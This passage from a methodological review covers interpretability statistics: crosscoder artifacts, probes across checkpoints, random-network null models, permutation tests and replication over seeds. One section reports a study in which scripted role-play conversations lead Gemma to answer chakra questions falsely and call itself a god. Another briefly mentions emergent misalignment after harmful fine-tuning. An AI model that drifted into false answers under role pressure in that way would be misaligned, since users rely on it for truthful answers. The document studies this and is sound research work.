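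The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the artificial example because the shared region is large. Its effective dimension is 65%, or about 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures, on average, $r/768$ of any set of directions, which is 13% for 100 dimensions and 65% for 500. Only overlap above that level is evidence of a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results support one cause of instability but don't show that it explains every unstable feature.

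When a group of features seems to disappear between checkpoints, a researcher can therefore use the overlap formula for PCA planes to test whether the subspace they spanned has also disappeared. If the subspace is still there, the new dictionary has probably divided the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across seeds. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. Pooling several seeds at each checkpoint is therefore a practical way to reduce the problem.

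### Features that look exclusive to the chat model

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ for input $x$, computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction for each model. The reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

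Here "base" is a model before fine-tuning and "chat" is the same model after training for conversation. The two models could also be two checkpoints from one training run. If the base direction of a feature has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The usual score for this is

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

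which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction is zero. Analysts call a feature "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are artifacts of the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder. That penalty is

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

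and it can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

**Complete Shrinkage** happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose an active concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation. If the training loss is half the squared error plus the penalty, the length that minimises the loss for each direction is its true contribution minus $\mu$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu=0.35$, the chat direction gets a length of 0.65 and the base direction gets zero. The score is then 1, although the base model has the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

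**Latent Decoupling** can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has strength $\alpha$ and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature adds $\alpha(1+1)=2\alpha$ to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder could instead learn one feature with no base direction and another with no chat direction. Together these add $\alpha(0+1)+\alpha(1+0)=2\alpha$ and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore the same either way, so training can produce an apparently chat-only feature and an apparently base-only one for the same concept. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.9.

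To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's strengths and its chat direction and finds the multiple that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is close to 0 if the concept is absent from the base model when the feature is active, and close to 1 if it is equally present in both models. The ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example, which is the concept's true relative strength, and 1 in the decoupling example.

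Latent Scaling can also show which of the two problems occurred. After Complete Shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. After Latent Decoupling, it is in the reconstruction, because other features represent it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculated one ratio for the unreconstructed part and another for the reconstruction.

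### What BatchTopK training changes

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of feature activations. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, a short base direction can survive if it improves the reconstruction. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept, because this uses two of the allowed activations instead of one.

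They compared the two crosscoders on five pairs of models, counting a feature as falsely exclusive if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features with L1 | False | Exclusive features with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
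| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. Only 13 of the 3,176 apparently exclusive L1 features in Gemma's chat model had both separate ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ scores.

The BatchTopK counts also don't measure how much fine-tuning added. The budget favours shared features, because one that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, more than an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models therefore don't show that their fine-tuning added no concepts. Dictionary size may also affect the counts. Another group's L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models had 16,384 features instead of 73,728, and 265 chat-only features instead of 3,176. That group also trained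 without Gemma's chat formatting, which may explain some of the difference.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the selected features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the selected BatchTopK features with the higher $\Delta$ scores closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, features with high $\Delta$ scores did no better than those with low scores, but ranking the same features by Latent Scaling identified effective ones. So the L1 crosscoder had learned some useful chat features that could not be identified using $\Delta$.

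Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Latent Scaling only uses inputs on which the feature is active. Suppose the base model uses a direction for threats in fiction, and the chat model uses the same direction for harmful requests. The direction is missing from the base model's activations on harmful requests, so the ratio is close to 0 and the feature looks new. A researcher could check by running a wide range of other texts through the base model and looking for strong activations along that direction. This kind of reuse seems common, since about 60% of the 109 pairs were active mainly in different contexts.

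The learned features may also depend on the random seed. BatchTopK removes most of the L1 artifact, but in ordinary SAEs it is about as sensitive to the seed as TopK. Training several crosscoders with different seeds would show whether the same 134 features reappear.

### Fixed and refitted probes

A probe tests activations for one property the analyst chose in advance. A common kind, logistic regression, learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled activations, then classifies a new activation $h$ by the sign of $w\cdot h+b$. To track a property across checkpoints or context lengths, researchers can train one probe and use it throughout, or refit the probe at each point. The two approaches can give very different curves.

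Suppose that true and false statements lie two standard deviations on either side of a boundary, with equal noise in every direction. The best probe is right 97.7% of the time. If the direction that separates them then turns steadily while the separation stays the same, a refitted probe stays at 97.7%, because the network has not lost any of the information. A fixed probe falls to 84% after a turn of 60 degrees, 50% after 90 and 16% after 120. Over a half-turn, more than two-thirds of the fall happens in the middle third, which could look like a sudden transition in a plot.

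Refitting a probe at each checkpoint can hide real changes. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate them perfectly, whatever the labels are. Researchers should therefore measure its accuracy on new examples that also differ in topic and wording. Even an accurate refitted probe may point in a very different direction from the previous one, so they should also report the angle between successive probes. Two probes trained on different samples from the same checkpoint may also differ in direction, so this angle needs a baseline from a single checkpoint, just as comparisons between dictionaries do.

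### Factuality during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied fixed probes to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes/no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained the probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then summed the differences between the probe's scores for the factual and non-factual answers. A negative total means the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as more factual.

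Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the result of their first probe by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two wrong answers. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give. To reduce this problem, they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labelled by what was actually true.

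They then placed prepared conversations in the prompt as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about its consciousness. In the other, written by a model and lightly edited, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. As these conversations went on, the new probe's scores reversed for questions about their subjects but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%.

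Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed script, so the model does not have to write the conversation itself.
- When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side that Gemma was playing.
- Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less, even when one was about a language model becoming conscious.
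- The reversal appeared in most layers where the probe worked at all. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and largely absent from the 4-billion one.

The generic questions are the most informative control. If the probe had stopped working in long prompts, it should have failed on them too. A broken probe would also be more likely to give scores near zero than consistently reversed ones. The activations for the conversation's subject therefore changed along the probe's direction, but it is less clear that this direction represents factuality.

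Suppose each answer's activation contains two numbers, $t$ and $r$. The first is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and the second is +1 if the answer fits the role the model is playing and −1 if it doesn't. With an empty prompt, true answers usually fit the role, so a probe that computes, for example, $0.3t+0.7r$ can do well. After the chakra conversation, true answers no longer fit the role, so their score falls from +1 to −0.4, while the score of false answers rises from −1 to +0.4. The probe now scores false answers above true ones, although $t$ has not changed. The opposite-day examples would prevent this only if the network represents an instruction to answer wrongly in the same way as a role built up over several turns.

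Refitting the probe on chakra questions at the end of the conversation would not show whether the representation of factuality had moved. All the true answers there have $t=+1$ and $r=-1$, so the new probe could succeed by predicting the opposite of $r$. Researchers would need to train the probe on many conversations, some with roles that fit the truth and some with roles that contradict it, and test it on conversations and subjects left out of training. If one probe then identified true answers both before and after the role-play, factuality would still be readable along a stable direction, and the original probe would have been partly reading something else. If only separately refitted probes worked, and they pointed in clearly different directions, that would be evidence that the representation had moved.

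Interventions can show which direction the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on activations just before the answer and pushed the activations along its direction. The push made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions with an empty prompt, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both contexts. So the same change can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though it does not always.

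This experiment does not test the factuality direction, because the activations came from a different point in the text and play a different part in producing the answer. A more direct test would change the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", first along the original direction and then along a refitted one, and compare how each change affects whether the model goes on to defend or retract the answer. If the original direction has an effect before the role-play but only the refitted one does afterwards, the direction that the model uses has changed.

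## Comparison with random networks and shuffled data

Probes, SAEs and similarity scores return a result for any network, including one that has learned nothing. To interpret that result, a researcher has to compare it with one from a null model, which lacks the claimed structure.

### The dead salmon and an untrained BERT

A brain scan of a dead salmon is the standard warning about skipping this comparison. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon photographs of people, alternating with periods of rest. They then tested whether the signal differed between the two conditions in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. The difference had a p-value below 0.001 in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. After they corrected for the number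 of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

By chance alone, about eight of 8,064 voxels would have a p-value below 0.001. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because the analysis smooths the scan, so neighbouring voxels tend to cross the threshold together. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked 260 brain-scanning papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that about a quarter had not corrected for multiple tests.

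*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The inputs were 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Several principal components of the averaged activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not trained on.

The correlations and the probe's success probably have different causes. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is significant at the 5% level. An analyst who tries ten components at each of 12 layers will find about six such correlations by chance, and correcting for 120 tests would remove most of them. The probe may be using real information. A random BERT still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different embeddings, so a sentence's average activation depends on its words. Correcting for multiple tests won't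 remove that information, but the probe's success isn't evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment.

The paper's appendix compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 random copies. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

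In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in every later layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, which gave a Z-score (the distance from the baseline average in standard deviations) of about 100 against guessing. Random layers reduced the explained variance to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained network's final layers outperformed the random ones with a Z-score of about 25, so training had added some spatial information, but the improvement was slight. The Z-score is large because random copies that share their embeddings give nearly identical results, so researchers should report the difference as well.

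### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs can also produce convincing results on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of them:

- **All weights random.** They redrew every weight from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it belonged to.
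- **Trained embeddings kept.** They redrew the other weights in the same way.
- **Step 0.** They used the published checkpoints from before training.
- **Noise control.** They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the inputs contained no consistent information about words.

To score a feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, because their random versions scored relatively low.

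The features of trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens. One feature at layer 20 of a fully random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but was automatically described as representing individuals or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low when a single token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. The noise control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Only the trained networks had features that both responded to many different tokens and matched their descriptions well.

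Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, though their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more in trained networks than in random ones. The average score could therefore stay nearly flat through training while the features changed from single words to broader concepts, and a study that relied on the score would miss a real transition.

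Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 on a test of how well single features match known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Because the language models were fully trained, these results are evidence about what the SAEs learned, but only weak evidence about what the language models learned.

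One of these baselines is only partly random, because training can move each feature direction as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction the SAE learns, so a good score may still depend on learning. The baseline with completely fixed directions is a stricter test.

### Calculating a p-value from null models

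The comparison with random networks becomes a formal test when the researcher uses enough of them. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the real network. The next step is to build $B$ null models and run exactly the same analysis on each. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's result, $T_b$ is the result for null model $b$, and $\#$ counts the null results at least as large as the real one.

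Suppose a probe on a trained network is right 81% of the time, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe on each of 99 random networks. If three of those probes reach at least 81%, the p-value is $(1+3)/100=0.04$. If ten do, it is 0.11. If none does, it is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 random networks.

The added 1 counts the real network as one of the 100. If the real network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would have a 4% chance of being in the top four. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2010), show that leaving out the 1 makes p-values too small by about $1/B$ and can make them exactly zero. The usual correction for multiple tests multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so it has no effect on a p-value of zero.

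When the null models are shuffled versions of the same data, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) adds that the formula is exact only if the shuffles differ from each other and from the original. Small datasets may not allow enough different shuffles to reach a small p-value. There are only 20 ways to divide six inputs into two labelled groups of three, so shuffling their labels can't give a p-value below 0.05.

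The result also depends on which random networks the researcher happens to draw. If the true p-value is 0.05, 99 draws will usually give an estimate between 0.02 and 0.10. Borderline results therefore need more draws, but the researcher has to choose the number in advance, because adding draws until the p-value falls below 0.05 would produce too many false positives.

### Searching 32 layers and 20 checkpoints

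A researcher who looks for a transition in 32 layers at 20 checkpoints runs 640 tests. At the 5% level, about 32 will be significant even if there is no transition. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* points out that in brain imaging, 100,000 tests at the same level give 5,000 false positives when there is no real effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes $0.05/640$, or about 0.00008, and it would take 12,799 null models to produce a p-value that small. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as Bennett and colleagues note for neighbouring voxels, and neighbouring layers of a transformer are correlated too.

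A better method is to run all 640 tests on each null model and keep only the largest result from each. These maxima form the null distribution for the largest result in the real network. This works because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest result crosses the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to use the same maxima to get a corrected p-value for each test.

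Suppose each result is a Z-score and only increases count. A single result must reach 1.64 to be significant at the 5% level. When there is no real effect, the largest of 640 independent results is typically about 3.1, and it must reach 3.78 to be significant at the same level. If the results are correlated enough to behave like 50 independent ones, the threshold falls to 3.08. The researcher doesn't need to know how strong the correlation is, because the null models' results are correlated in the same way. This is why the method detects more real effects than the Bonferroni correction, as *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* notes in its review of similar searches in radiotherapy. With 99 null models, the method can still give a corrected p-value as low as 0.01.

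All the layers in one draw have to come from the same null model so that the correlations between layers match. Every draw also has to include any smoothing, tuning or choice of a best layer, as with calibrated similarity scores. The results also need a common scale. If activations in deep layers have larger norms and larger raw changes, those layers will supply nearly every maximum, and a real change in an early layer will go undetected. Dividing each result by its spread among the null models at the same layer and checkpoint prevents this.

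Using the maximum limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits a claim that a transition happened somewhere. A researcher who wants to find every layer that changed may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. This allows some false positives but misses fewer real changes.

Neither correction makes the size of the largest jump trustworthy. The search tends to select places where noise added to the change, so the jump will tend to look smaller on new data. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error from multiple testing. Researchers can avoid it by finding the layer and checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring the jump with another.

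### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes some structure and keeps the rest, and this determines which question it can answer.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | Does the result require any learned weights? |
| Some blocks of layers reset | Embeddings and all other layers | Does the result depend on what those blocks learned? |
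| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | Could the analysis find a match with meaningless labels? |
| Shuffled input order | Network and the words in each prompt | Does the result depend on word order? |
| Earlier checkpoint | Architecture and everything learned up to then | Did the structure appear after that point? |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | Starting model and training procedure | Is the change specific to the content of the training data? |

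The wrong null model can make a result look better supported than it is. For example, the probe on the random BERT could pass a test with shuffled labels, because the words in a review predict its sentiment. A low p-value from that test means the activations contain information about sentiment, whether or not the network learned it.

Partial resets can retain most of what the network learned. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares a trained classifier with an "untrained" one in which only the layers on top of the language model were randomised. Similar results from both versions would show that the analysis is insensitive to those layers, but not that it would give the same result on a fully random network.

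The choice of fully random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that the trained models resembled the networks with redrawn weights more than they resembled the step-0 checkpoints. They suggest this is because the redrawn weights had the same scale as the trained ones. A difference between a trained model and its step-0 checkpoint may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights rather than what they encode.

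For a claim about context length, shuffling the prompt is often more useful than randomising the network. In the word-grid experiment, shuffling would keep each word's count but remove the information about which words are neighbours. If the grid still appeared, the prompt's structure could not be the cause.

A fine-tune on neutral answers is the natural null model for the claimed transition in emergent misalignment. The neutral answers should be the same length as the harmful ones, and both runs should use the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps. If the local cosine also spiked near step 200 in most of the neutral runs, the harmful content would be an unlikely cause. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 neutral runs, which is practical for small adapters but not for large language models trained from scratch.

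A network with random weights has no training history, so comparing a trained network with it can't show whether a change during training was sudden. Testing that requires null models that change gradually, such as the smooth random trajectories used to check PCA paths.

### Random rotations and shuffled checkpoints

*The Dead Salmons* lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null model. They take little compute and suit claims about individual coordinates, such as whether single neurons correspond to concepts. They also suit tests of a fixed probe, because rotating the activations moves the property away from the direction the probe reads.

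Randomly rotated copies of the data don't work as a comparison for measures that ignore rotation, such as CKA, effective dimension or the distances between points. Every rotated copy gives exactly the same result as the original, so all $B$ null results count as at least as large as the original, and the p-value is 1 however strong the structure is. In practice, rounding errors may put some copies slightly above the original and others below, which makes the p-value meaningless. A probe refitted after each rotation has much the same problem, because it can learn the rotated direction.

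Shuffling the checkpoints fails for a different reason. Shuffle tests assume that, without a real effect, any order would have been equally likely. Checkpoints violate this assumption because each one starts from the weights of the one before.

Suppose a quantity rises by exactly 1 at each of 20 checkpoints. The best-fitting single step explains about 75% of its variance, as it would for any straight line. If the researcher shuffles the checkpoints, only about one order in 92,000 fits a step that well. A test with 99 shuffles will therefore almost certainly give $p=0.01$, and the researcher may report steady drift as a significant transition. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the checkpoints are in random order, but it doesn't test whether the change was a step or a steady drift.

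If the statistic is instead the largest jump between neighbouring checkpoints, shuffling hides real transitions. For example, a quantity might be 0 at the first ten checkpoints and 1 at the last ten. Its largest jump is 1, but every shuffled order also contains a jump of 1, so the p-value is 1. Correcting for multiple tests solves neither problem. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about brain scans, where slow drift and correlation over time need separate corrections.

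### Structure that random networks inherit

One objection to using random networks as null models, which Heap and colleagues raise themselves, is that these networks contain real structure. A random network still transforms its inputs, and an SAE trained on it may describe that transformation correctly.

Some of the structure comes from the inputs. Suppose an embedding is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many possible features, only a few of them active, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ gives

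$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may therefore find these features in the layer's output even though the network has learned nothing.

The architecture can also add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active features than the original vectors needed. In tests with artificial data, the outputs were almost as sparse when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open whether the inputs or the architecture matters more. The high interpretability scores seem to require consistent inputs, because the scores fell close to chance in a noise control where tokens no longer had fixed embeddings.

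*The Dead Salmons* accepts that this structure is real but argues that the relevant quantity is how much the trained network adds to what a random one already has. If a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network and 74% on random ones, and guessing is right 50% of the time, training has added 6 points of accuracy, not 30. This is the right comparison for a claim about transitions during training, because structure that existed before training can't be a result of it.

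The difference between a probe's scores on trained and random networks can still underestimate what the trained network has learned. A trained layer might compute a review's sentiment from whole phrases, while a probe on a random layer does nearly as well by recognising individual words. The scores would then be close even though the two layers do very different things.

The comparison is more informative when individual words don't reveal the property being tested. "The food was good but the service was bad" and "The service was good but the food was bad" contain the same words, so counting words can't show whether the food was good. A random transformer also receives word order, so the random baseline is still necessary, but it should be much lower. Heap and colleagues cite some support for this from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure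 from trained models than from random ones. A concept such as a knight fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so a random network is less likely to inherit it from a single input token.

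## Repeating the measurement across samples and training runs

A comparison with random networks can show that a result requires training, but not that a second training run would reproduce it. Most claims about transitions are about training in general, so researchers have to repeat the training as well as the measurement.

### Levels of replication

| Level | What changes | What repetition tells the researcher |
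|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | The random choice of words in an answer | How this model responds to this prompt |
| Prompts | The input text | How this model responds to such prompts |
| Training runs | Initial weights, order of the data, or both | What this training setup tends to produce |
| Datasets | The training text | Whether the result depends on the data |
| Model families | Architecture and training method | Whether other kinds of model behave the same way |

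Repeating a measurement at one level gives no information about the levels below it in the table. In the study of emergent misalignment, Rao and colleagues graded 400 answers at a time, but they drew the answers from eight questions and did not repeat the training runs. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed repeats only the analysis, because the network being studied stays the same.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a trained model as one sample from a population of possible models. On that view, 1,000 prompts on one model are a single observation about training. Suppose the size of a jump has a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$ between runs and $\sigma_p$ between prompts within a run. With $R$ runs and $P$ new prompts for each, the standard error of the average jump is

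$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{RP}}.$$

If $\sigma_r$ is 5 points and $\sigma_p$ is 40, one run with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 5.2 points. A million prompts would reduce it only to 5.0. Ten runs with 100 prompts each also take 1,000 measurements, but their standard error is 2.0. An analyst who treated the 1,000 prompts on one model as independent observations about training would report a standard error of 1.3 instead of 5.2.

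Resampling should follow the same levels, with the analyst drawing whole runs with replacement, then prompts, then sampled outputs for each prompt. All the checkpoints of a run stay together because they share a history. If every run received the same prompts, the analyst draws one set of prompts and uses it for all of them. With a single run, resampling can't estimate the variation between runs, because it draws the same run every time. With five runs, it underestimates the standard error by about 11%.

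### Fifty training runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original models, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are packed into batches, so the runs can't show which of the two causes a difference between runs.

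Nearly all the runs went through similar phases. Accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, as did the performance of probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment. Most of the probes levelled off by about step 10,000. Agreement between seeds on individual answers peaked near step 1,000, at 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, then fell to about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models at first choose the same wrong answers, so the peak may not reflect shared knowledge.

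The angle between probes fitted at successive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees. This roughly follows the learning rate, which rises during a warm-up of about 2,000 steps and then declines. Every run used the same schedule, so if the schedule caused the pattern, all ten seeds would show it. Repeating the training with a longer warm-up would test whether it did. Checkpoint spacing may also contribute, because the gaps between the published checkpoints double repeatedly early in training.

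Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases in the weights by fitting a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. They used five states, and 48 of the 50 runs never returned to an earlier one. This is weak evidence of sudden change, because the method would also divide a steady drift into several states. The timing is also unclear, because the paper's text puts the two middle changes of state between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its table puts them between about 18,000 and 73,000.

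The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Their training loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and their weights skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one. Both runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably from the states. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. A researcher with only one run at this size could have picked one of these seeds and mistaken its collapse for a normal phase of training.

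### When attention to the previous token appears

Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in those proportions. Trott looked for heads that attend mainly to the token immediately before. For a text of $n$ tokens, if $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$, the score is

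$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

He computed this "1-back" score on ten short stories for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, and followed the highest-scoring head in each model. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared around step 1,000. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The location of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A study that tracked one fixed layer could therefore find the transition in one seed and miss it in another.

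Trott estimates that the attention pattern begins between steps 512 and 2,000. The checkpoints he lists jump from step 1,000 to step 50,000, so the upper end of that range depends on the curve he fitted. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, using all 154 checkpoints for each of nine Pythia-14M seeds. Trott also found that 1-back attention started earlier and reached a higher peak in larger models. Part of that difference may come from choosing the best head, since larger models have more heads to choose from. He did not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions.

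Runs can change at the same time and still learn different things. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds. The seeds' predictions converged between steps 16 and 256, when the models were learning how common each word is, and diverged between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context. After that, predictions slowly converged again across seeds of the larger models, but hardly did across seeds of the smallest. The training loss fell throughout, as it did during the three geometric phases that Li and colleagues found.

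Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up may distort these early phases. Their sample is also smaller than it may seem, because the ten pairs come from only five seeds. Each seed appears in four pairs, so an analyst should resample seeds instead of pairs.

### Averaging and aligning runs

Averaging several runs can hide a sudden transition. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 in a single step, at different points spread between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The average rises by 0.1 at each jump and looks like a smooth ramp, although no run changed gradually. A shaded band showing the spread between runs doesn't reveal the jumps either.

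The median can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a gradual change look sudden. If the share of runs that have jumped from 0 to 1 grows slowly from 40% to 60%, the median still goes from 0 to 1 almost at once. Plotting each run as a separate line avoids both problems.

To compare the shapes of the jumps, the analyst can align the runs by shifting each curve so that its event falls at time zero. But aligning pure noise on its largest rise also produces a jump. In ten runs of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, measured at 20 checkpoints, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints averages about 2.6, so the aligned average jumps by that amount at time zero and stays near zero elsewhere. If the noise accumulates from one checkpoint to the next, as it can in training, the aligned average shows a lasting step.

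The remedy is to find the event with one measure and plot a different one. Splitting the prompts into two halves, one for finding the event and one for plotting, is weaker because it removes noise from the prompts, but a random fluctuation in the weights still affects both halves.

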